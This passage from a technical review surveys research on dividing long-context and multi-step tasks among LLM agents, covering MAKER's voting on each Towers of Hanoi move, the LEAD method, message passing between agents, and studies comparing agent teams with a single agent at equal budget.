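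A chain's results also depend on the reading order, since each message has room for only part of what came before. In *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept related pieces close together instead of following document order. On multiple-choice questions about books, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 30.3 per cent with the small model Qwen-3-14B, and from 82.8 to 85.1 per cent with the much stronger GPT-4.1.

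*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps the text outside the model's context and lets the model decide how to divide it, by writing code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to other models. How much this helps depends on how the work grows with the length of the text. Finding one phrase takes about the same work in any text, and GPT-5 could do it alone. The work of classifying every entry and counting the results grows in proportion to the length, and the work of comparing every entry with every other grows with the square of the length. GPT-5 scored 44.0 on a counting task and 0.1 on a comparison task when it read the whole text. With code and calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it scored 56.0 and 58.0. With code but no calls, it scored 36.0 and 43.9, so the calls account for all of the gain on counting but only about a quarter of the gain on comparing.

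Simple splitting would do badly on the comparison task. If a program cuts a text into ten equal pieces, about 90 per cent of pairs of entries are split between two pieces, so no reader sees both entries. Readers can instead label each entry and leave the comparing to code. But a model that can call others can also call them too often. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of these tests with two open models, reports redundant calls that used up time and tokens and spoiled the format of the answers.

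*Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a small Qwen model trained to divide documents among copies of itself, each with 8,000 tokens of context. On OOLONG, a benchmark of counting and similar tasks, it scored 0.61 on texts of 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 by reading the whole text. At 320,000 tokens, they scored 0.47 and 0.48 respectively. There were only 30 questions at each length, so small differences mean little. The copies found hidden facts perfectly at every length, but their score for naming the most common words in a text fell from 1.00 to 0.18. They passed on only part of their counts, so a word that is common overall can be left out if it is not among the most frequent in any one piece.

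### Three sources of error

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide the errors of such systems into three parts. Suppose first that every reader writes the best possible message and an ideal manager combines them. If the answer still falls short, the cause is dependence between the pieces. Replacing the ideal manager with the real one adds the errors of faulty combination. Replacing the ideal messages with real ones adds the readers' own mistakes, which become more frequent as pieces get longer. If each stage keeps a share ρ of the achievable score, then

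ρ(system) = ρ(dependence) × ρ(combination) × ρ(reading).

With shares of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, for example, the system keeps 68 per cent of the score. Shorter pieces make reading more reliable, but they separate more related passages and give the manager more messages to combine. An intermediate size is therefore often best.

As with Anchan and Sen's chains, splitting a long enough text among several readers must beat using a single reader if the single reader's errors grow fast enough with length. The proof by Xu and colleagues assumes that the losses from dependence between pieces and from combining the readers' results grow at most linearly with length, so it does not cover tasks whose pieces depend heavily on each other.

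They tested five models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba on six tasks with about 128,000 tokens of text. These are the scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The tasks use different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | 1,000-token pieces | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number in a list | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
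| Answer open questions | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Summarise a book | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Name a hidden character in a script | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Splitting helped on the first five tasks if the pieces were a suitable size. Trying each size on five sample documents usually found the best one or one nearly as good. On the last task, a model has to work out who is speaking from how the characters treat each other throughout the script, and it almost always failed when the pieces were small. But it scored only 0.18 even with the whole script, so the task was also hard for this model without splitting.

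On the number task, two weaker models beat a stronger one when they worked on pieces of the list. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the whole list, while Llama 70B scored 0.57 on pieces of 16,000 tokens and GPT-4o mini scored 0.55 on pieces of 4,000. GPT-4o and Llama were already close on lists of 1,000 tokens, where they scored 0.67 and 0.63. GPT-4o also scored 0.62 on a list of 16,000 tokens, so it would probably have gained from splitting too. These models date from 2024, and newer ones lose less accuracy on simple searches as the text gets longer. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.95 on the retrieval tests in *Trained Agentic Context Management* at every length up to 320,000 tokens.

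The number task also shows how a bad instruction can make a good split fail. Suppose one reader has 3, 8 and 9, another has 5, 6 and 10, and the question is which number is second-smallest. If each reader answers the question for its own piece, the manager receives 8 and 6 but not the correct answer, 5. Each reader has to report its two smallest numbers instead. Xu and colleagues had a planning model write such instructions, and these worked better than the plain ones. They count the difference as an error of combination, although in this example the 5 is already missing from the readers' messages to the manager. They did not measure the three parts of their decomposition directly, so it is more useful for thinking about a failure than for measuring its causes.

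### How much the readers have to tell each other

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, ask how much communication a task needs even if nobody makes mistakes. They divide an input of N items equally among w agents, each a simplified version of the neural networks behind language models. They then derive the total work, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another (a measure of waiting time) and the number of messages. Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

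| Task | Total work | Waiting time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | w | constant | constant |
| Track a changing state | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Follow k linked facts | at most wk | k | k |

These tasks work with any number of agents, as long as each piece fits in a context window. The effect of adding more agents depends on the task.

In a lookup, every agent searches its part of a directory for the same name. Only one agent finds it and sends the number to the manager. A directory ten times as long needs more agents but still only one useful message. Splitting the directory doesn't make the lookup faster, because a network of this kind can find an entry in about one step however long its list is.

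Suppose a lamp is initially off and a log of 1,024 entries records, for each moment, whether someone pressed the switch. One agent needs about 1,024 steps to work out whether the lamp ends up on. If 32 agents read 32 entries each in parallel, each can report after about 32 steps whether its entries flip the lamp. Combining the reports in pairs takes another five rounds, for a total of about 37 steps, roughly 28 times fewer. But every agent has to report, because changing any entry changes the answer.

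Each report about the lamp is a single bit, but reports about other states have to be longer. If the log records swaps among five balls in five bins, an agent has to say where its stretch moves the ball in each bin. There are 120 possibilities, so the report needs about seven bits. The agents can still work in parallel because each can describe the effect of its swaps without knowing how the balls were arranged at the start. The possible effects of a chapter on the rest of a novel can't be reduced to such a short list.

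Questions that depend on a chain of linked facts get no such speedup in the worst case. To find the boss of George's friend, an agent must first identify the friend, and the agent who knows that person's boss cannot help until then. A chain of k links may take k rounds of messages, however many agents take part.

For any task, one agent with a large enough context could play all the roles in turn, so splitting never reduces the total work by more than a constant factor. Splitting can reduce the waiting time, but only if the number of messages grows.

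Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these predictions with two Llama models, using fixed rules for which agent read what and who wrote to whom. The baseline was eight agents who each read the whole input and voted. In lookups, splitting the input made little difference on short lists and helped on longer ones. For the lamp problem, written as a string of ones and zeros, combining reports in a tree did best, and its lead grew with the length of the string. More messages shortened the waiting time, as predicted, but with very many messages it rose slightly because the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure. For linked facts, rounds of questions generally beat voting, though sometimes not when there were only four links, and the waiting time rose with the number of links. These trends match the theory, but the researchers did not compare a team with one agent on an equal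 budget.

Real agents also make mistakes, which the bounds ignore. If each combining step is wrong with probability ε, and there are M steps, the final answer to the lamp problem is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M)/2.

Combining a string of 256 entries four at a time takes 85 steps. Two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is wrong only when an odd number of steps go wrong. If 1 per cent of steps go wrong, the answer is wrong 41 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. If 0.1 per cent go wrong, it is wrong 8 per cent of the time.

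### When a message helps an agent with a narrow view

Work can also be divided so that one agent reads the full context and another chooses the next action. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a sender that reads everything and writes up to 128 tokens to an executor, which otherwise sees only its own part of the task. The executor has to name the right target, such as a file or a tool, and the right kind of action. The researchers ran the same steps giving the executor no message, the full context or the sender's message. The executor was Qwen3.5-9B, and the sender was usually a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters. In the last column, the sender was another copy of the executor's model.

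| Benchmark | No message | Full context | Message from larger model | Message from same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| RepoBench (completing code) | 64.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 74.6% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL (choosing a function) | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 91.0% |

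Messages from the larger model helped on the two coding benchmarks, where the executor's own view left out useful material, but hurt performance on the last two, where the executor already had nearly all the information it needed. On ContextBench, messages helped only when the sender was a stronger model, and a message from the same model was worse than none. Full context was worse still, even on steps where the whole exchange stayed under about 8,000 tokens, so length alone does not explain the harm.

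Xie and colleagues describe the value of a message as a gain minus a "protocol tax". The gain is how much the message could reduce errors if an executor of that kind used it as well as possible. The tax is how much the message widens the gap between the real executor and that ideal. This decomposition is true by definition, and the experiments do not measure the gain and the tax separately.

The harm on ToolSandbox may have come largely from bad advice. With messages from GPT-5.4, six OpenAI executors each scored at least 99 per cent there, compared with 65 to 80 per cent without a message. When three OpenAI executors received messages from the larger Qwen model instead, their accuracy fell from 88 per cent with the first four tokens to 25 per cent with all 128. That test used only 20 steps, chosen partly because the sender had failed on them, so it exaggerates the harm, but it suggests that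 stronger executors also followed the bad advice.

A correct message can also fail if the executor cannot use the form it comes in. Suppose an executor can only follow rules that say to act if a number reaches some cutoff. The full context contains a number from 0 to 7, and the executor should act if it is at least 4, so a cutoff of 4 is always right. Now suppose the sender rewrites 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 2, 4 and 6, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 as 1, 3, 5 and 7. The message still contains everything the executor needs, because an odd number means "act". But no cutoff separates odd numbers from even ones, and the best cutoff gets three of the eight cases wrong. With a larger range of numbers, the error rate approaches one half.

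Language models are more flexible than this imaginary executor, and the effect on them was smaller. When Xie and colleagues replaced the plain names in a message with indirect descriptions of the same target and action, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on τ-bench, 6 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and did not change on BFCL.

An executor can also understand a message but choose the wrong action. The researchers gave eight executors the same messages on ContextBench. Qwen3.5-9B named the right target 73 per cent of the time and then almost always chose the expected action. GLM-5 named the right target 74 per cent of the time, but its overall score was only 38 per cent. In a related test, GLM-5 and two other models often chose to read the right file when the expected action was an edit.

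Reading a file before changing it is often sensible, so some of these failures may be due to how the steps were scored. The same problem affects the largest gain in the study, on bug fixes from SWE-bench Lite, where accuracy rose from zero without a message to 52 per cent with one. Without a message, the executor named the right file about 90 per cent of the time, but read it or ran a test instead of editing it. The sender may have helped mainly by telling the executor to start editing. The scores cover only the next step, so they do not show how many bugs the pair would have fixed.

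## A million-step puzzle solved one step per agent

If several agents do the same step and vote, they can outvote an occasional mistake like the one that spoiled the lamp calculation. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that gave each agent a single move of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and held a vote on every move. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

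The puzzle starts with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Cognizant, whose lab led the work on MAKER, describes in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) an earlier test by Apple researchers in which reasoning models tried to write out the whole solution alone. The models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

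### One move per agent

Each MAKER agent received the puzzle's rules, a method for solving it, the current position of the disks and the previous move. Under this method, if the previous move was not of the smallest disk, the agent moved the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it made the only legal move that used another disk. The agent replied with its move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next agent's prompt.

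This short handoff contains everything the next agent needs, because the right move depends on where the disks are and whether the smallest one has just moved, but not on how the other disks got there. An agent near the end of the puzzle therefore has no more to read than one near the start. The error rate per step also stayed about the same when the puzzle had more disks. However, every agent has to write out the whole position, which a single agent listing its moves could skip.

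With a million handoffs, even a tiny loss at each one would make the run fail. A 95 per cent chance of a perfect run requires an average log-loss per step below about 0.00000005 nats. The handoff tax that Anchan and Sen estimated for their ledger, 0.036 nats, is more than 700,000 times as large.

### Voting on every move

For each move, MAKER collects answers from separate calls to the same model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match, so the vote also catches mistakes in copying the position.

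Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap the right and wrong votes. The result is an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the chance that the vote picks the right answer is

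1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Meyerson and colleagues use this formula, raising it to the power s for a task of s steps. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps. The puzzle is slightly longer than that, so the chance of a perfect run is about 34 per cent. With k = 4, a vote goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99 per cent.

In this example, each extra vote of lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead, k, therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes, which is barely more than k for a reliable model. A model with p = 0.6 would need k = 42 and about 210 votes per step for a 95 per cent chance of finishing.

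The table shows some of the estimates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The costs are projections for a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run.

| Model | Wrong answers per step | Lead needed (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
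| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |

gpt-4.1-nano has the lowest price per token of the proprietary models, but it would have been one of the most expensive to use because it needs so many votes. Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini over gpt-oss-20b because its online service was more dependable. At gpt-4.1-mini's estimated error rate, using one agent per move without voting would have led to about 2,300 mistakes. With k = 3, the formula gives a 99 per cent chance of a perfect run.

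### Why longer turns would cost more

MAKER could instead have given each agent m moves and held a vote on the whole sequence. Two answers would then match only if they agreed on every move. If each move is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^m, which falls exponentially as m grows. With p = 0.99, it is 37 per cent for 100 moves and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 moves. Wrong answers rarely match each other either, because they can go wrong in different places, so nearly all the votes would be wasted. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the total cost of solving a puzzle with s moves grows in proportion to p^(−m) × s × ln s.

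The exponential cost comes from requiring exact agreement on everything an agent did during its turn, so this calculation doesn't show that long turns are wasteful in themselves. Each agent could make several moves while the system voted on them one at a time. Without voting, a turn of several steps can be better than a single step, as in Anchan and Sen's formula for the best turn length.

### Answers that MAKER throws away

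Before the vote, MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks for another. Most answers are much shorter. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, compared with around 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. In one very long answer, the model made an early mistake, found several legal moves where the method should have left only one, and kept trying to resolve the contradiction until it ran out of tokens.

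Long or badly formatted answers are so rare that removing them hardly changes the average error rate, but they matter because they tend to occur on the same steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole puzzle. When the researchers kept the long answers and repaired the badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong much more often. Discarding these answers removed some of the double errors.

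In the full run, the first three votes settled the great majority of the steps, but step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The smallest disk had just moved, and the right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some answers then listed disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and others at the top. These counted as different answers, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win.

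### When every sample makes the same mistake

The formula assumes that the votes are independent. Two samples from one model share the same training and prompt, so they may misread a position in the same way. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting on competition mathematics, estimates the effect by counting N votes as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6 independent votes, and no number of votes counts as more than about 3.3.

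Anchan and Sen give a simple model of how correlated errors limit a majority vote. With probability ρ, all the samples share one outcome, right or wrong. Otherwise, they are independent. If a single sample is wrong with probability ε, the vote's error rate falls towards ρε, but not below it, as the number of samples grows. With ε at 5.5 per cent and ρ at 0.12, this limit is about 0.7 per cent. In this model, gpt-4.1-mini could have a 95 per cent chance of solving the million-step puzzle only if ρ were below about 1 in 45,000.

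Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues asked gpt-4.1-mini for the same 10,000 steps twice and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is weaker evidence that errors were independent than it seems, because a correlation of 0.1 would still have left about an 11 per cent chance of seeing no overlap. At that correlation, the resulting error floor would have meant about 230 errors in the full puzzle. The error-free full run is much better evidence, even though it is only one run.

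In Anchan and Sen's more general model, the floor depends on how many steps the worker model gets wrong more than half the time, so the correlation alone does not determine it. In the example above, the floor could be anywhere from zero to 3.1 per cent. A worker model can therefore be highly accurate on average and still have no chance of finishing if it usually gives the same wrong answer on one step.

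Mixing different models, a remedy Meyerson and colleagues suggest, doesn't always work, because the models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Giving copies of one model different strategies isn't dependable either. *Model Capability Dominates* tested this on mathematics problems and rejected the idea.

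### Following a method and finding one

The main objection to the million-step result is that the agents did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. The prompt gave them a complete method, and the researchers had already defined the steps. A MAKER agent only has to apply one of two rules to a list of disks, whereas Christiano's textbook writers would have to find a way to divide up general relativity. A short computer program can solve the puzzle exactly, with very little computation.

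Meyerson and colleagues accept that the experiment tests execution, not what they call insight. They supplied the method because otherwise they could not have told whether a failed run came from a bad plan or from a mistake in following a good one. They add that language models most often suggest this method when asked to find one. As for the computer program, they reply that they wanted to measure how long a chain of model calls can stay reliable, and the puzzle's known solution made every step easy to check.

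This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it limits what the result shows about splitting hard problems. Many real jobs include long stretches of routine work, and models often fail at these even with a correct plan. But in most of the experiments described earlier, the hard part was finding a useful way to divide the problem or noticing that the current division was wrong, and MAKER cannot change its plan partway through.

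In a small second experiment, the agents split up the problems themselves. Some agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated to a fixed depth. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and reached 95 per cent accuracy on six-digit numbers, beating a single agent on both. This is a modest test of whether agents can find a decomposition, since the model has probably seen many explanations of how to split up a multiplication.

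Systems for mathematical research have to divide much less familiar problems. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which one agent turns a proof strategy into a list of subproblems and records their dependencies. Another agent combines several such plans into one. The first agent is told to avoid "tiny bookkeeping steps", the kind of step MAKER relies on. It also receives earlier failed proofs and a checker's comments so it can revise the division.

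### A puzzle with a few hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested isolated steps on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It has a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers at one end, n blue ones at the other and an empty cell between them. The checkers slide into the empty cell or jump over a checker of the other colour until the two groups have swapped places. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 with 13 checkers of each colour. The prompt again included a complete method.

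On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 per cent on every step, so voting could correct its mistakes. On Checkers Jumping, it did almost every step reliably, but from n = 12 upwards it got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

Voting makes such a step less reliable. If each answer is right with probability 0.4 and the wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of six does so only 8 per cent of the time. When the vote is wrong, the next agent receives a wrong board and has nothing to compare it with, so it continues as if the board were right. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

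They compared isolated steps, the same steps with a three-vote lead, and their own method, also called LEAD, which lets agents look beyond a single step when they disagree. These are the shares of puzzles solved, mostly from 50 runs each:

| Model and n | Moves | Isolated steps | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
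| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle almost every time but never solved the 255-move puzzle, so length does not explain these failures. The hard steps also differed between models, so a mixed group of models might do better here than it did on Colombian law, but Pushkin and Abbé did not try one.

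Most of o4-mini's errors on this puzzle came when it wrote out the new board after choosing a correct move. On two of its hardest steps, it usually left one red checker out of a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker. Most of the voters therefore passed on a board with the same error. Disks in Towers of Hanoi have different numbers, which makes a missing one easier to notice. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but have not tested this.

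A format check might also have prevented many of these failures. MAKER's check rejects any position that does not contain each of the twenty disks exactly once. A similar check for Checkers Jumping could reject boards with the wrong number of checkers before the vote. Pushkin and Abbé's voting agents had no such check, so the results do not show that MAKER would fail on this puzzle with a suitable one. Writing such a check requires knowing a property that every correct handoff must have, which is easy for a game board but hard for a summary of research.

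### Starting a move or two earlier

LEAD first collects several independent answers for the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, agents write out the next eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already made. It counts each remaining sequence's answer for the disputed step as a vote, and keeps collecting sequences until one answer leads by three votes. Voting only on the disputed step avoids the exponential computation needed to vote on whole sequences.

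Looking ahead can reveal a mistake, because a wrong board may lead to a contradiction a few moves later. But it also adds work, and it made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy steps. Starting earlier can help even more. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step with n = 15 right half the time when it started at that step, 74 per cent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier.

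Pushkin and Abbé tested LEAD with parts removed. Without the extra moves ahead, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 fell from 76 to 28 per cent, and GPT-5.2's at n = 15 fell from 100 to 32 per cent. Without the sequences that started from the earlier position, o4-mini's rate fell to zero and GPT-5.2's to 60 per cent. When LEAD also used sequences from two moves back, GPT-5.2 solved every n = 15 puzzle without looking further ahead.

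LEAD used about 7.0 million tokens per attempt for o4-mini at n = 13, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 460,000 for isolated steps. Larger votes would probably not have matched LEAD's accuracy, since o4-mini usually preferred the wrong answer on the hardest steps. LEAD can fail when all its first answers agree on the same mistake. To avoid this for GPT-5.2 at n = 17, Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70, which brought the total to 43.5 million tokens per attempt. LEAD did worse than ordinary voting on one easier case, a Qwen model at n = 14, where it solved 84 per cent of the puzzles while voting solved all of them.

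In a simpler arrangement, each agent made as many moves as it could before passing the board to a fresh one. This usually did worse than one step per agent, but GPT-5.2 did better with it on the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé think it helped there because agents began their turns at different places, often on an easy step, and reached the hard steps after making a few correct moves.

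## Agent teams compared with one agent at equal budget

MAKER's researchers divided a puzzle into moves and gave their agents a complete method for solving it. Someone who sets up a team of agents for financial research or programming usually has neither a complete method nor a ready-made division of the work, and has to decide whether the team will do better than one agent with the same budget. Studies disagree on this question.

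### The same tasks under five structures

The largest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five structures:

- A single agent does all the work in one loop of reasoning and tool use.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them or holding a vote.
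- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks what they send back.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate their results in several rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also send each other some messages.

Each structure was tested on six benchmarks. One model was missing from two benchmarks, which leaves 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate with two kinds of team.

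| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer an analyst's questions | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research a question in web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Do office tasks such as email | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve software issues | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Do command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
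| PlanCraft | Craft items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The centralised team answered 63.1 per cent of the finance questions, and the independent team completed 17.0 per cent of the Minecraft tasks. The decentralised team did best on web research (+9.2 per cent) and office work (+5.6 per cent). The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent.

The agents' logs contain a possible reason why the extremes are so far apart. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

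On a finance question about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then the company's filings, but covered too little. In the team, one agent researched news and regulation, another filings, and a third the effect on operations. None needed to know what the others had found, and the orchestrator then combined their reports.

### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues report that they gave every structure the same total of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per attempt, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. The single agent could take at most 10 steps. A centralised team could run five rounds, with three agents taking three steps each per round, for a total of 45 steps, not counting the orchestrator's. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3.

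Overall, the single agent succeeded in 46.6 per cent of attempts and the centralised team in 46.3 per cent. But for the same number of tokens, the single agent had 67.7 successes and the centralised team had 21.5. If these figures are right, the team used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. Perhaps the 4,800 tokens cover only reasoning and exclude the messages between agents.

The losses are therefore more convincing than the gains. Teams did badly at Minecraft even though they probably had a larger budget. Some of their gain on finance questions may come from extra searching, and a single agent with 45 steps might also have had time to read the filings properly.

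### Central checking and larger teams

Kim and colleagues use the tokens in agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, compared with a single agent. They call this measure "error amplification" and report values of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. They attribute the low figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

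The effect on final results was far smaller. Single agents failed in 53.4 per cent of attempts, centralised teams in 53.7 per cent and independent teams in 63.0 per cent, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. Central checking helped compared with no checking, but on average centralised teams did no better than one agent.

Larger teams also need more turns. Kim and colleagues estimate that n agents take about 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 turns in total, which is 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. If the whole team shared 4,800 tokens, three agents would have about 200 tokens per turn and ten would have about 30. The researchers conclude from this that each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents.

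The limit is less firm than the formula suggests, because the curve was fitted to the averages of a few structures, none with more than four agents. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in a decentralised team.

### What the regression can predict

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the success rate of each combination from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. Its R² on combinations left out of the fitting was 0.373, so it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in their success rates. A regression with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360.

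The coordination measures therefore added very little. One reason may be that the researchers used a single value of each measure per structure for all six benchmarks. Such a value cannot reflect that the same team needs many messages for one task and few for another.

The study also reports that the formula identifies the best structure in 87 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice among the five. Picking the best structure is much easier than predicting how often a team will succeed. The held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the formula was fitted to other models' results on them. When Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models doing web research, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team did better.

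The most widely applicable finding, if it holds, is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This fits the large gain on finance questions and the small losses on software issues. The three newer models follow the same pattern. On the web research questions, GPT-5.2 went from 45 per cent alone to 48 per cent with its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 34 to 48 per cent.

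The statistical support for this result is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their best-supported. Results on the same benchmark resemble each other, so 260 combinations from six benchmarks provide much less evidence than 260 independent observations would. After a correction for this, the term for how the benefit of more agents fades was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The term for a single agent's success rate remained significant (p = 0.004), but this shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too.

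Chance can also create part of the pattern. If a single agent gets lucky on a small set of tasks, its score is too high and the team's gain looks too small. Two of the benchmarks had only 20 tasks, so a typical score on them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### Equal thinking tokens on linked questions

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more directly, by limiting thinking tokens. They used questions that require several linked facts, drawn from the FRAMES collection and the four-link questions in MuSiQue. They tested a Qwen model, a DeepSeek model and two versions of Gemini 2.5 at six limits from 100 to 10,000 tokens.

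Besides the sequential team and the team that solves subtasks in parallel, the comparison includes three designs in which every agent receives the whole question. In one, four agents have different roles, such as finding facts or looking for pitfalls. In another, two agents answer and criticise each other. In the third, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one of the answers. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both collections.

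| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
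| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent did best from 500 tokens upwards. With 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully, so the first row is of little use for comparing them. At 10,000 tokens, teams whose agents all saw the whole question had almost caught up, but the two teams that divided the question were still about three to four points behind. Dividing the question seems to have hurt performance more persistently than dividing the budget.

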